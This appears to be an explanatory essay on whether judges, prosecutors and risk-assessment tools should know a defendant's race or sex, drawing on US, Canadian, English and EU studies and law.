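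Shaffer's main argument against blinding is that a prosecutor who does not know a defendant's race cannot correct for earlier bias. Suppose a Black man and a white man have each committed four offences, but the police and courts have convicted the Black man of three and the white man of two. If a blinded prosecutor adds 8 percentage points to the chance of prison for each conviction, the Black man's chance rises by 24 points and the white man's by 16. The weights Shaffer found in North Carolina were 7.2 points per conviction for Black defendants and 9 for white defendants. With those weights, the increases would be 21.6 and 18 points, so knowing race would cut the gap from 8 points to 3.6.

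In 2019, Black North Carolinians were 3.8 times as likely as white ones to receive a prison sentence. She estimated that if the state had required equal treatment of defendants with similar arrests and records, the ratio would have been 4.6, about 20% higher.

The effect of equal treatment on the number of Black people sent to prison depends on how the state made treatment equal. If prosecutors and judges had treated Black defendants as they treated similar white defendants, 696 more Black people with felony records would have received prison sentences, an increase of about 26%. If they had treated everyone like the average defendant with a similar file, the number of Black people in prison would have risen by about 10%. If they had treated white defendants as leniently as Black ones, that number would not have risen, and the disparity would have grown only because fewer white people went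 to prison.

These estimates are for a rule that fixes punishment by charge and record. Blinding prosecutors to race leaves them more freedom than that. A prosecutor who distrusts drug arrests, for example, could give old possession convictions less weight for everyone without knowing anyone's race. That would help more Black defendants than white ones if more of them have such convictions.

Shaffer's argument is stronger if Black defendants' records exaggerate their past crimes. She tested this by checking how well old convictions predicted new arrests within five years. An additional low-level felony conviction raised the chance of rearrest by 3.4 percentage points for Black defendants and 4.8 for white defendants. The difference came almost entirely from arrests for property, violent and sex offences, where police have less discretion than in drug cases. A conviction therefore seems to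 be weaker evidence about a Black defendant, as in the imagined city where half of all arrests of Black residents are false. But rearrest is a biased measure. Defendants in prison also cannot be rearrested, though the results were similar when Shaffer looked only at people who had not gone to prison.

She also worries that blinding could make unequal outcomes look fair. If prosecutors never see race, the public may conclude that any remaining gap reflects real differences in crime, even if the police created much of it before the file reached the prosecutor.

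### Replies to Shaffer's argument

Shaffer acknowledges that prosecutors do not always reduce disparities. In earlier work with Emma Harrington, she found that prosecutors' discretion increased disparities in North Carolina in the 1990s and early 2000s, so blinding might have helped then. She also cites Starr and Rehavi, who found that between 2004 and 2009 federal prosecutors were more likely to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences against Black defendants than against similar white ones. Naddeo, however, found that prosecutors in South Carolina reduced disparities between 2015 and 2020, which supports Shaffer.

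The effect of blinding therefore depends on where and when it is done, and a single statewide rule will probably help defendants in some prosecutors' offices and harm them in others. Shaffer expects her findings to apply outside North Carolina, because doubts about the police have spread across the country, but she has no comparable survey from another state.

A more basic objection is that correcting for race is itself unequal treatment. The two men in Alamance County had the same record, and the one who went to prison was white. He may have grown up in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and the Black man may have deserved every conviction. A prosecutor who assumes otherwise is judging both by what she believes about their groups, which is statistical discrimination. Shaffer acknowledges that prosecutors may be using race as a proxy for past bias, much as police use it as a proxy for crime.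 She thinks a white defendant would be unlikely to win a constitutional challenge, partly because courts are reluctant to infer a prosecutor's intent from statistics, but this doesn't make the practice fair.

Nobody can check whether prosecutors correct by the right amount. If Black and white defendants' records are equally accurate, a white man with three convictions is treated more harshly under the North Carolina weights than an equally guilty Black man, since his record adds 27 points instead of 21.6. If the records are very biased, the weights correct too little. Earlier prosecutors may already have made allowances for bias, so today's prosecutors could be correcting twice, though Shaffer doubts that past corrections were large enough for this to matter.

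A Black defendant also benefits from the correction only if his case happens to go to a prosecutor in the unit who believes that the system is biased. Shaffer calls prosecutors' discretion a second-best remedy and would not design a system around it. She suggests that giving old convictions less weight, or limiting police stops, might reduce disparities without asking each prosecutor to judge how biased a record is.

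California's race-blind charging allows such corrections at the second review, but few prosecutors may want to write that they dropped a case because the defendant was Black.

### What happens when judges receive risk scores

A risk score normally gives a conviction the same weight whatever the defendant's race. In principle, judges could correct for this, as some North Carolina prosecutors did with criminal records. Judges in Kentucky seem to have done the opposite.

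A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom the state's tool rated low or moderate risk, but judges could override the default. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants rated moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The racial gap in bail decisions grew after the law took effect.

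She found another cause, which was that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often than judges in counties with more Black residents. This can create a racial gap in releases even if each judge treats both races the same. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants with moderate scores, and its judge releases 80% of each group. Another has 50 of each, and its judge releases 50%. Together they release 69% of the white defendants and 55% of the Black ones. Hiding race from both judges would leave this 14-point gap unchanged.

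Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could safely avoid prison. Its risk scores took account of age and sex but not race. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. Racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they found some evidence that disparities grew in the courts that relied on the tool most.

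The Virginia judges had a reason to depart from the scores, because courts have long treated youth as grounds for a milder sentence. So an override isn't necessarily a mistake or a sign of bias. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. A court that allows overrides therefore needs to know which judges improve on the tool.

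### What court records leave out

Court records almost never include decisions by people who did not know the defendant's race. They can show that judges or prosecutors treated Black and white defendants differently, but not what the same people would have done without knowing the defendant's race. Shaffer's 20% is an estimate of what a rule would have done, and Arnold and colleagues' 4.2 points include disparities that blinding could not remove.

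Findings from court records also depend on how officials and researchers classify defendants. Arnold and colleagues counted Hispanic defendants as white or Black in their main analysis. When they instead compared non-Hispanic white defendants with everyone else, the disparity rose from 4.2 to 11.2 points. In North Carolina, court staff often recorded Hispanic defendants as Black or white, so Shaffer had to use surnames to identify some of them.

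Officers see drivers less clearly after dark, so researchers can compare real traffic stops made when race was visible with stops made when it was sometimes hidden. Court cases usually don't allow this comparison. Shaffer cites Horrace and Rohlin, who found larger racial disparities in stops during the day. The comparison isn't perfect, since different people may drive at night.

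## Laws that require, permit or forbid knowing the attribute

Researchers can look for racial bias in court records only because officials wrote down the defendants' race. Laws determine whether officials may record it and who may use it afterwards. Some of these laws govern what goes into a risk tool, some govern what a judge or prosecutor reads in the file, and others govern audits that compare results across groups. A legal system can forbid the use of race for one of these purposes and require it for another.

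| Law or ruling | Governs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Protection Clause | Mainly the model | Very probably bars race as an input; lawyers dispute sex |
| US Justice Department rule of 2025 | Audit | Keeps race data but ends liability for unequal effects |
| California's race-blind charging law | File | Hides race at the first review |
| *R. v. Gladue* (Canada) | File | Requires judges to consider an Indigenous offender's background |
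| *Ewert v. Canada* | Audit | Requires the prison service to check its tools on Indigenous prisoners |
| English Act of 2025 on pre-sentence reports | File | Forbids guidelines that link reports to race |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Audit | Permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias |

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in the United States

American lawyers distinguish unequal treatment, which they call disparate treatment, from unequal effect, or disparate impact. A county's bail tool would treat defendants unequally if it added a point to every Black defendant's score. Suppose instead that it adds a point for being unemployed, and that 30 of every 100 Black defendants and 15 of every 100 white defendants are unemployed. The tool then treats all unemployed defendants alike, but its effect is unequal because Black defendants get the extra point twice as often.

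The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds governments and mainly restricts unequal treatment. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an unequal effect does not violate the clause unless officials meant to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it upheld a Black man's death sentence in Georgia despite statistics showing large racial disparities, because they did not prove that anyone in his case had meant to discriminate. Someone who challenged the unemployment point would have to show that the county chose it to harm Black defendants.

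When a government openly classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The test for sex is less demanding and requires a rule substantially related to an important aim. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed the case law and found that most legal scholars think using race as an input to a risk tool would fail strict scrutiny. No court had yet decided the question, but every commonly used criminal-justice tool they surveyed left race out.

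Courts would probably reject a tool that used race to improve its accuracy, because they object to predicting a person's behaviour from their race even when the statistics are right. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled for a Texas prisoner whose own lawyer had called an expert who linked being Black with future violence. The Court added that a state plainly could not make such an argument itself.

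A few scholars disagree. Yang and Dobbie describe J.C. Oleson's argument that preventing crime is a compelling interest and that risk tools predict crime less accurately without race. He compared using race in these tools to using it as a "plus factor" in university admissions, which was legal at the time. But the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023. The COMPAS studies also found that adding race barely improves accuracy, so a government would struggle to show that it needs to include race.

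### Gender and accuracy in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and risk assessments that rated him "extremely high risk". Loomis appealed, arguing in part that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, violated his right to due process by taking gender into account.

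The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both, as the validation studies of sex-blind tools suggest. The court therefore concluded that using gender served accuracy and not a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender.

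The ruling did not decide whether considering gender violates equal protection, because Loomis did not bring that claim. He did cite *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had data showing that police arrested 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving. The Court thought this link between sex and drunk driving was far too weak to justify restricting every man of that age.

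Sonja Starr, a law professor, argues that the same reasoning rules out gender in risk tools. John Monahan, one of the researchers who tested the federal PCRA tool, argues that preventing violence is an important aim and that gender is substantially related to predicting it. Unlike the Oklahoma law, which used sex almost alone, a risk tool combines it with age and criminal record and leaves the decision to a judge. But Starr's objection still applies to any points a man receives only for being a man. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government called the use of gender a serious constitutional question but advised the Court not to take this case, and the Court declined it.

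The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because its developer kept the formula secret. Loomis thought gender was one of the risk factors. The state argued that the tool scored men and women identically and then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. If the state was right, using gender could make comparisons between men and women less accurate. For example, a raw score of 20 might be higher than 50% of men's scores and 70% of women's. A woman with that score would rank higher among women than a man with the same score would among men, although she would usually be less likely to reoffend. A judge who treated the rankings as levels of risk would be too harsh on her. The court approved the use of gender without deciding which description was right.

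The ruling did restrict how judges use COMPAS scores. A score can't determine a sentence, and any report containing one must include several cautions. One is that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. But the caution gives no figure for the size of any error, and a judge who responds by discounting only minority defendants' scores is using their race. In Broward County, where the same score meant roughly the same risk of rearrest for Black and white defendants, such a discount would have made the judge's estimates less accurate, at least if arrests are a fair measure of reoffending.

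### Why leaving out race may not be race-neutral

Yang and Dobbie argue that American law forbids the wrong thing. They call a prediction race-neutral only if it uses no information about a person's racial group, directly or through proxies. Removing race from a tool's inputs does not meet that standard, because the remaining inputs partly act as proxies for race.

One example uses 100 imaginary defendants, half of them Black and half white. Black defendants and people with a criminal record are more likely to miss court, and Black defendants are more likely to have a record. A statistical model that includes race adds 33 percentage points to the predicted risk for being Black and 54 for having a record. If the model leaves out race, it adds 71 points for a record, because having a record then also partly indicates race. The table shows the risks these weights imply.

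| Defendant | Race included | Race left out | Yang and Dobbie's first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Black, no record | 37% | 11% | 20% |
| White, record | 58% | 82% | 74% |
| Black, record | 91% | 82% | 74% |

Their first method estimates the weights with race included, then gives every defendant the same average value for race. The weight on a record stays at 54 points, and a defendant's own race never affects the score. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, race is in the trainer but not in the screener. The average predicted risk is 37% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants, compared with 32% and 67% when the tool simply leaves race out.

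The second method estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone, on the theory that policing has distorted white people's records less. Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on New York City's pretrial data. Every commonly used input in that data, including the current charge, was correlated with race, so removing all the correlated inputs would have left nothing to predict with. Both methods led to substantially fewer detentions of Black defendants than the usual kind of tool.

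The methods can misstate risk. In the example, the first one puts white defendants without a record at 20%, although the model with race puts them at 4%. A court that adopted it would knowingly overstate their risk. That is easier to defend if the racial gap in the data comes from uneven policing than if it comes from missed court dates, the outcome in the example, which courts record themselves. The second method assumes that a conviction raises risk by the same amount for everyone. Shaffer's rearrest figures from North Carolina suggest that it does not. With those figures, the method would add 14.4 points to the risk of a Black defendant with three convictions, although the figure for his own group would add only 10.2.

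It is also doubtful that courts would accept either method. Yang and Dobbie think both methods respect the ban on racial classification, since two people who differ only in race get the same score. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that judges would probably treat fairness techniques that use race as affirmative action, because the case law has come to bar numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. The 2023 admissions ruling has increased that risk.

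Developers who try to remove proxies instead have no clear legal test for what counts as one (Fagan, 2025), and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that the definition of a racial proxy is far from obvious. Fagan proposes preferring the tool whose inputs are the weakest proxies for the protected attribute. A court could then compare two imperfect tools without forbidding any input, but someone would need race data to make the comparison.

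### Federal changes to unequal-effect rules in 2025 and 2026

The Constitution does not forbid unequal effects, but some federal rules did. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and for decades the Justice Department's regulations under it also covered practices with a discriminatory effect. A county court with a federal grant could have faced an investigation over its risk tool even if nobody had meant to discriminate. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens could not sue over discriminatory effects under these regulations, so enforcement depended on the government.

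In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for unequal effects as far as possible. On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations. The department will no longer investigate such claims or bring enforcement actions over them, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation made the same change to its regulations. Liability for unequal effects in employment remains because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, but the executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority.

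The Justice Department argues mainly that the old rule pushed organisations into using race. An agency that could be liable for a racial gap had to look for gaps, and might then change its decisions to balance the numbers, which is itself unequal treatment. The department also calls the two standards confusing and costly. It considered the argument that checking for unequal effects can expose hidden discrimination, but concluded that the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. Willett, in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*, notes that the department skipped the usual public comment period and departed from its own and the courts' earlier readings of the law.

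The practical change may be modest. The Department of Justice had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews over the five financial years to 2024, although it made about 5,900 awards in 2023 alone. It does not know how many of those cases concerned only unequal effects, and it describes its enforcement since 2001 as sporadic. Its regulations still expect recipients to have racial and ethnic data available, and the department and private plaintiffs can use those data as evidence of intentional discrimination. So a recipient must be able to show its programmes' results by race, but it no longer has to justify a gap unless there is evidence of intent. It therefore has little reason to analyse the data closely, since a finding of bias would be evidence against it but would not require it to correct the tool.

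### Canada: judges who must know

Canadian judges must take an offender's Indigenous identity into account at sentencing. Since 1996, the Criminal Code has required them to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". The Supreme Court of Canada explained this duty in *R. v. Gladue* (1999), the case of a young Cree woman who had pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of her partner. The sentencing judge had thought the provision did not help her because she lived in a town rather than an Indigenous community. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that, for any Indigenous offender, judges must consider background factors, such as poverty or family breakdown, that may have helped bring the person to court, and the kinds of sentence that might suit the person's heritage.

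Canadian judges often learn about an Indigenous offender's background from a "Gladue report", whose writer typically interviews the offender and relatives. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that judges should consider this background because Indigenous people made up about 12% of federal prisoners in 1997 but only 3% of the population, and judges had some power to reduce the imbalance.

In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Court answered the criticism that the rule is a discount based on race. It held that hardship linked to colonial history can reduce a person's blame for a crime, and that the reduction is not automatic. Any offender may ask a judge to consider a hard childhood, but the judge must consider it for an Indigenous offender. The Court also held that Indigenous offenders do not have to prove that the hardship caused the crime. The rule has not ended the overrepresentation of Indigenous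 people in prison, who made up roughly a third of federal prisoners by the early 2020s. It may still have had an effect, because judges control only part of what sends people to prison.

Canadian courts have extended part of this approach to Black offenders. In *R. v. Morris* (2021), the Ontario Court of Appeal heard the case of a young Black man convicted of carrying a loaded handgun. The trial judge had read one report on anti-Black racism in Canada and another on Morris's own life. Lawyers often call a report that combines the two an Impact of Race and Culture Assessment. The appeal court held that judges may use such evidence to decide how much blame an offender deserves, if there is some connection between racism and the circumstances of the crime. It also held that the evidence does not make a gun crime less serious, and it refused to apply the Criminal Code's wording on Indigenous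 offenders to Black offenders when Parliament had not. The court found the original sentence too short and raised it to two years less a day, but did not send Morris back to prison.

In *Gladue* and *Morris*, the judges asked how much blame an offender deserved, whereas risk tools estimate what the offender will do next. Unemployment and a troubled childhood may reduce an offender's blame, but they usually raise the risk score if the tool includes them. A judge who receives both a Gladue report and a risk score may therefore have to weigh the same facts both for and against the offender.

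In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk. He argued that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, and the Supreme Court ruled by seven to two that the service had breached this duty. The service had known about the concern for years and had kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it. The Court noted that if the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk, those prisoners could face stricter security and unjustified refusals of parole.

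The Court required the prison service to audit the tools for bias, but did not find that they were biased. What should follow depends on the results. The Court also rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ruling leaves open whether a tool should give Indigenous prisoners separate scores, but the service cannot do the audit without knowing which prisoners are Indigenous.

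### England and Wales: who gets a report

A 2025 dispute in England was about when a judge should receive more information about a defendant. A pre-sentence report, usually written by a probation officer, describes an offender's circumstances and risk. On 5 March, the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a guideline listing kinds of offender for whom a report would normally be necessary, including women, young adults and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

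Politicians from several parties objected that this created "two-tier" justice, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill Briefing*. Suppose two men commit identical burglaries and both grew up in care, but only one belongs to an ethnic minority. Under the guideline, his ethnicity alone would normally have led to a report, which might persuade the judge not to send him to prison. The other man would have needed to fit another category on the list. The council's chairman, Lord Justice William Davis, answered that the guideline concerned only the information that judges receive and did not decide the sentence. He was right, but so were the politicians, because that information can change the sentence. The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, introduced emergency legislation hours before the guideline was due to take effect on 1 April.

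Parliament passed the *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* on 19 June. Sentencing guidelines on pre-sentence reports may no longer include any provision "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender" (UK Parliament, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*, 2025). The Act lists race, religion or belief, and cultural background as examples, so the ban probably covers sex too. The Sentencing Council's *Amendments to be made to sentencing guidelines* (2025) announced changes to its guidelines as a result.

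The Act governs the grounds on which courts request pre-sentence reports. It does not require anyone to remove race from a report, or stop a judge from ordering one for a particular offender. The charity Working Chance argues in *A step backward* (2025) that judges will nonetheless sentence with less information. In the House of Lords debate, one member complained that the emergency timetable had cut the time for reflection and consultation, according to Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025).

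Asking for reports in every serious case would meet both sides' main concern, because judges would learn about ethnic minority defendants without treating them as a separate category. It would also cost more, since probation officers would have to write more reports. A cheaper rule could ask for reports on defendants who have spent time in care or risk a first prison sentence, and might still lead to reports on more minority defendants if those circumstances are more common among them. The circumstances would then be a proxy for ethnicity, used to give people more attention instead of a higher score. Such a rule would seem to comply with the Act, which restricts how a guideline is framed, not its effects.

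### The European Union: sensitive data for finding bias

EU data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. This makes bias hard to find, because a developer may need to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system discriminates. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a clash between data protection and anti-discrimination law. Sex is not a special category, so the obstacle is greater for race than for sex.

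The EU's AI Act of 2024 included an exception in Article 10(5) for the developers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples of these systems include tools that criminal courts, probation officers and prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI systems.

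Suppose a developer wants to test whether a tool that predicts reoffending overstates the risk for Roma defendants. The developer may use data on ethnicity only if that is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, take measures such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It may not let other parties have the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

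The European Union justifies the wider exception by the public interest in protecting people from discrimination, and notes that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system. This seems to let a court examine how its own staff respond to a score, as well as the score itself. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but Parliament and the Council restored "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity and a clearly limited scope in January 2026, the National Law Review reports.

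Article 4a mainly governs the audit, but it may also apply to the model, because it covers correcting bias as well as detecting it. A developer could perhaps use ethnicity to estimate the weights, as Yang and Dobbie propose, and then delete it, but this would not work for a tool that needed each defendant's ethnicity to produce a score. EU courts may also be less willing than Wisconsin's to allow the use of sex to improve accuracy. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics. That ruling was about insurance, so it doesn't settle the question for risk tools.

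The safeguards make some audits harder. University researchers may be unable to check a court's tool under this exception, because the developer cannot pass on the data. Deleting the data also prevents later comparisons with the same records, although the Wisconsin court warned that jurisdictions using risk tools must keep monitoring the tools' accuracy as populations change. Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Article 4a does not require anyone else to do so.

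The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply each system in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output) and override it. The article contains no rule about whether overseers should know the race or sex of the person being judged, so a system could comply whether its overseer is a judge who meets the defendant or a clerk who sees only a case number.

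Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough, and ask whether the law should instead regulate the risk directly. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, told IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea". In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who could overrule biased advice mostly followed it, which supports these doubts. Human overseers are unlikely to notice such bias unless someone also tests for it, as Article 4a permits.

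That permission already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes reoffending tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until then, a European court that uses an older reoffending tool may be allowed to collect the data needed to test it for ethnic bias, but the AI Act does not require it to.
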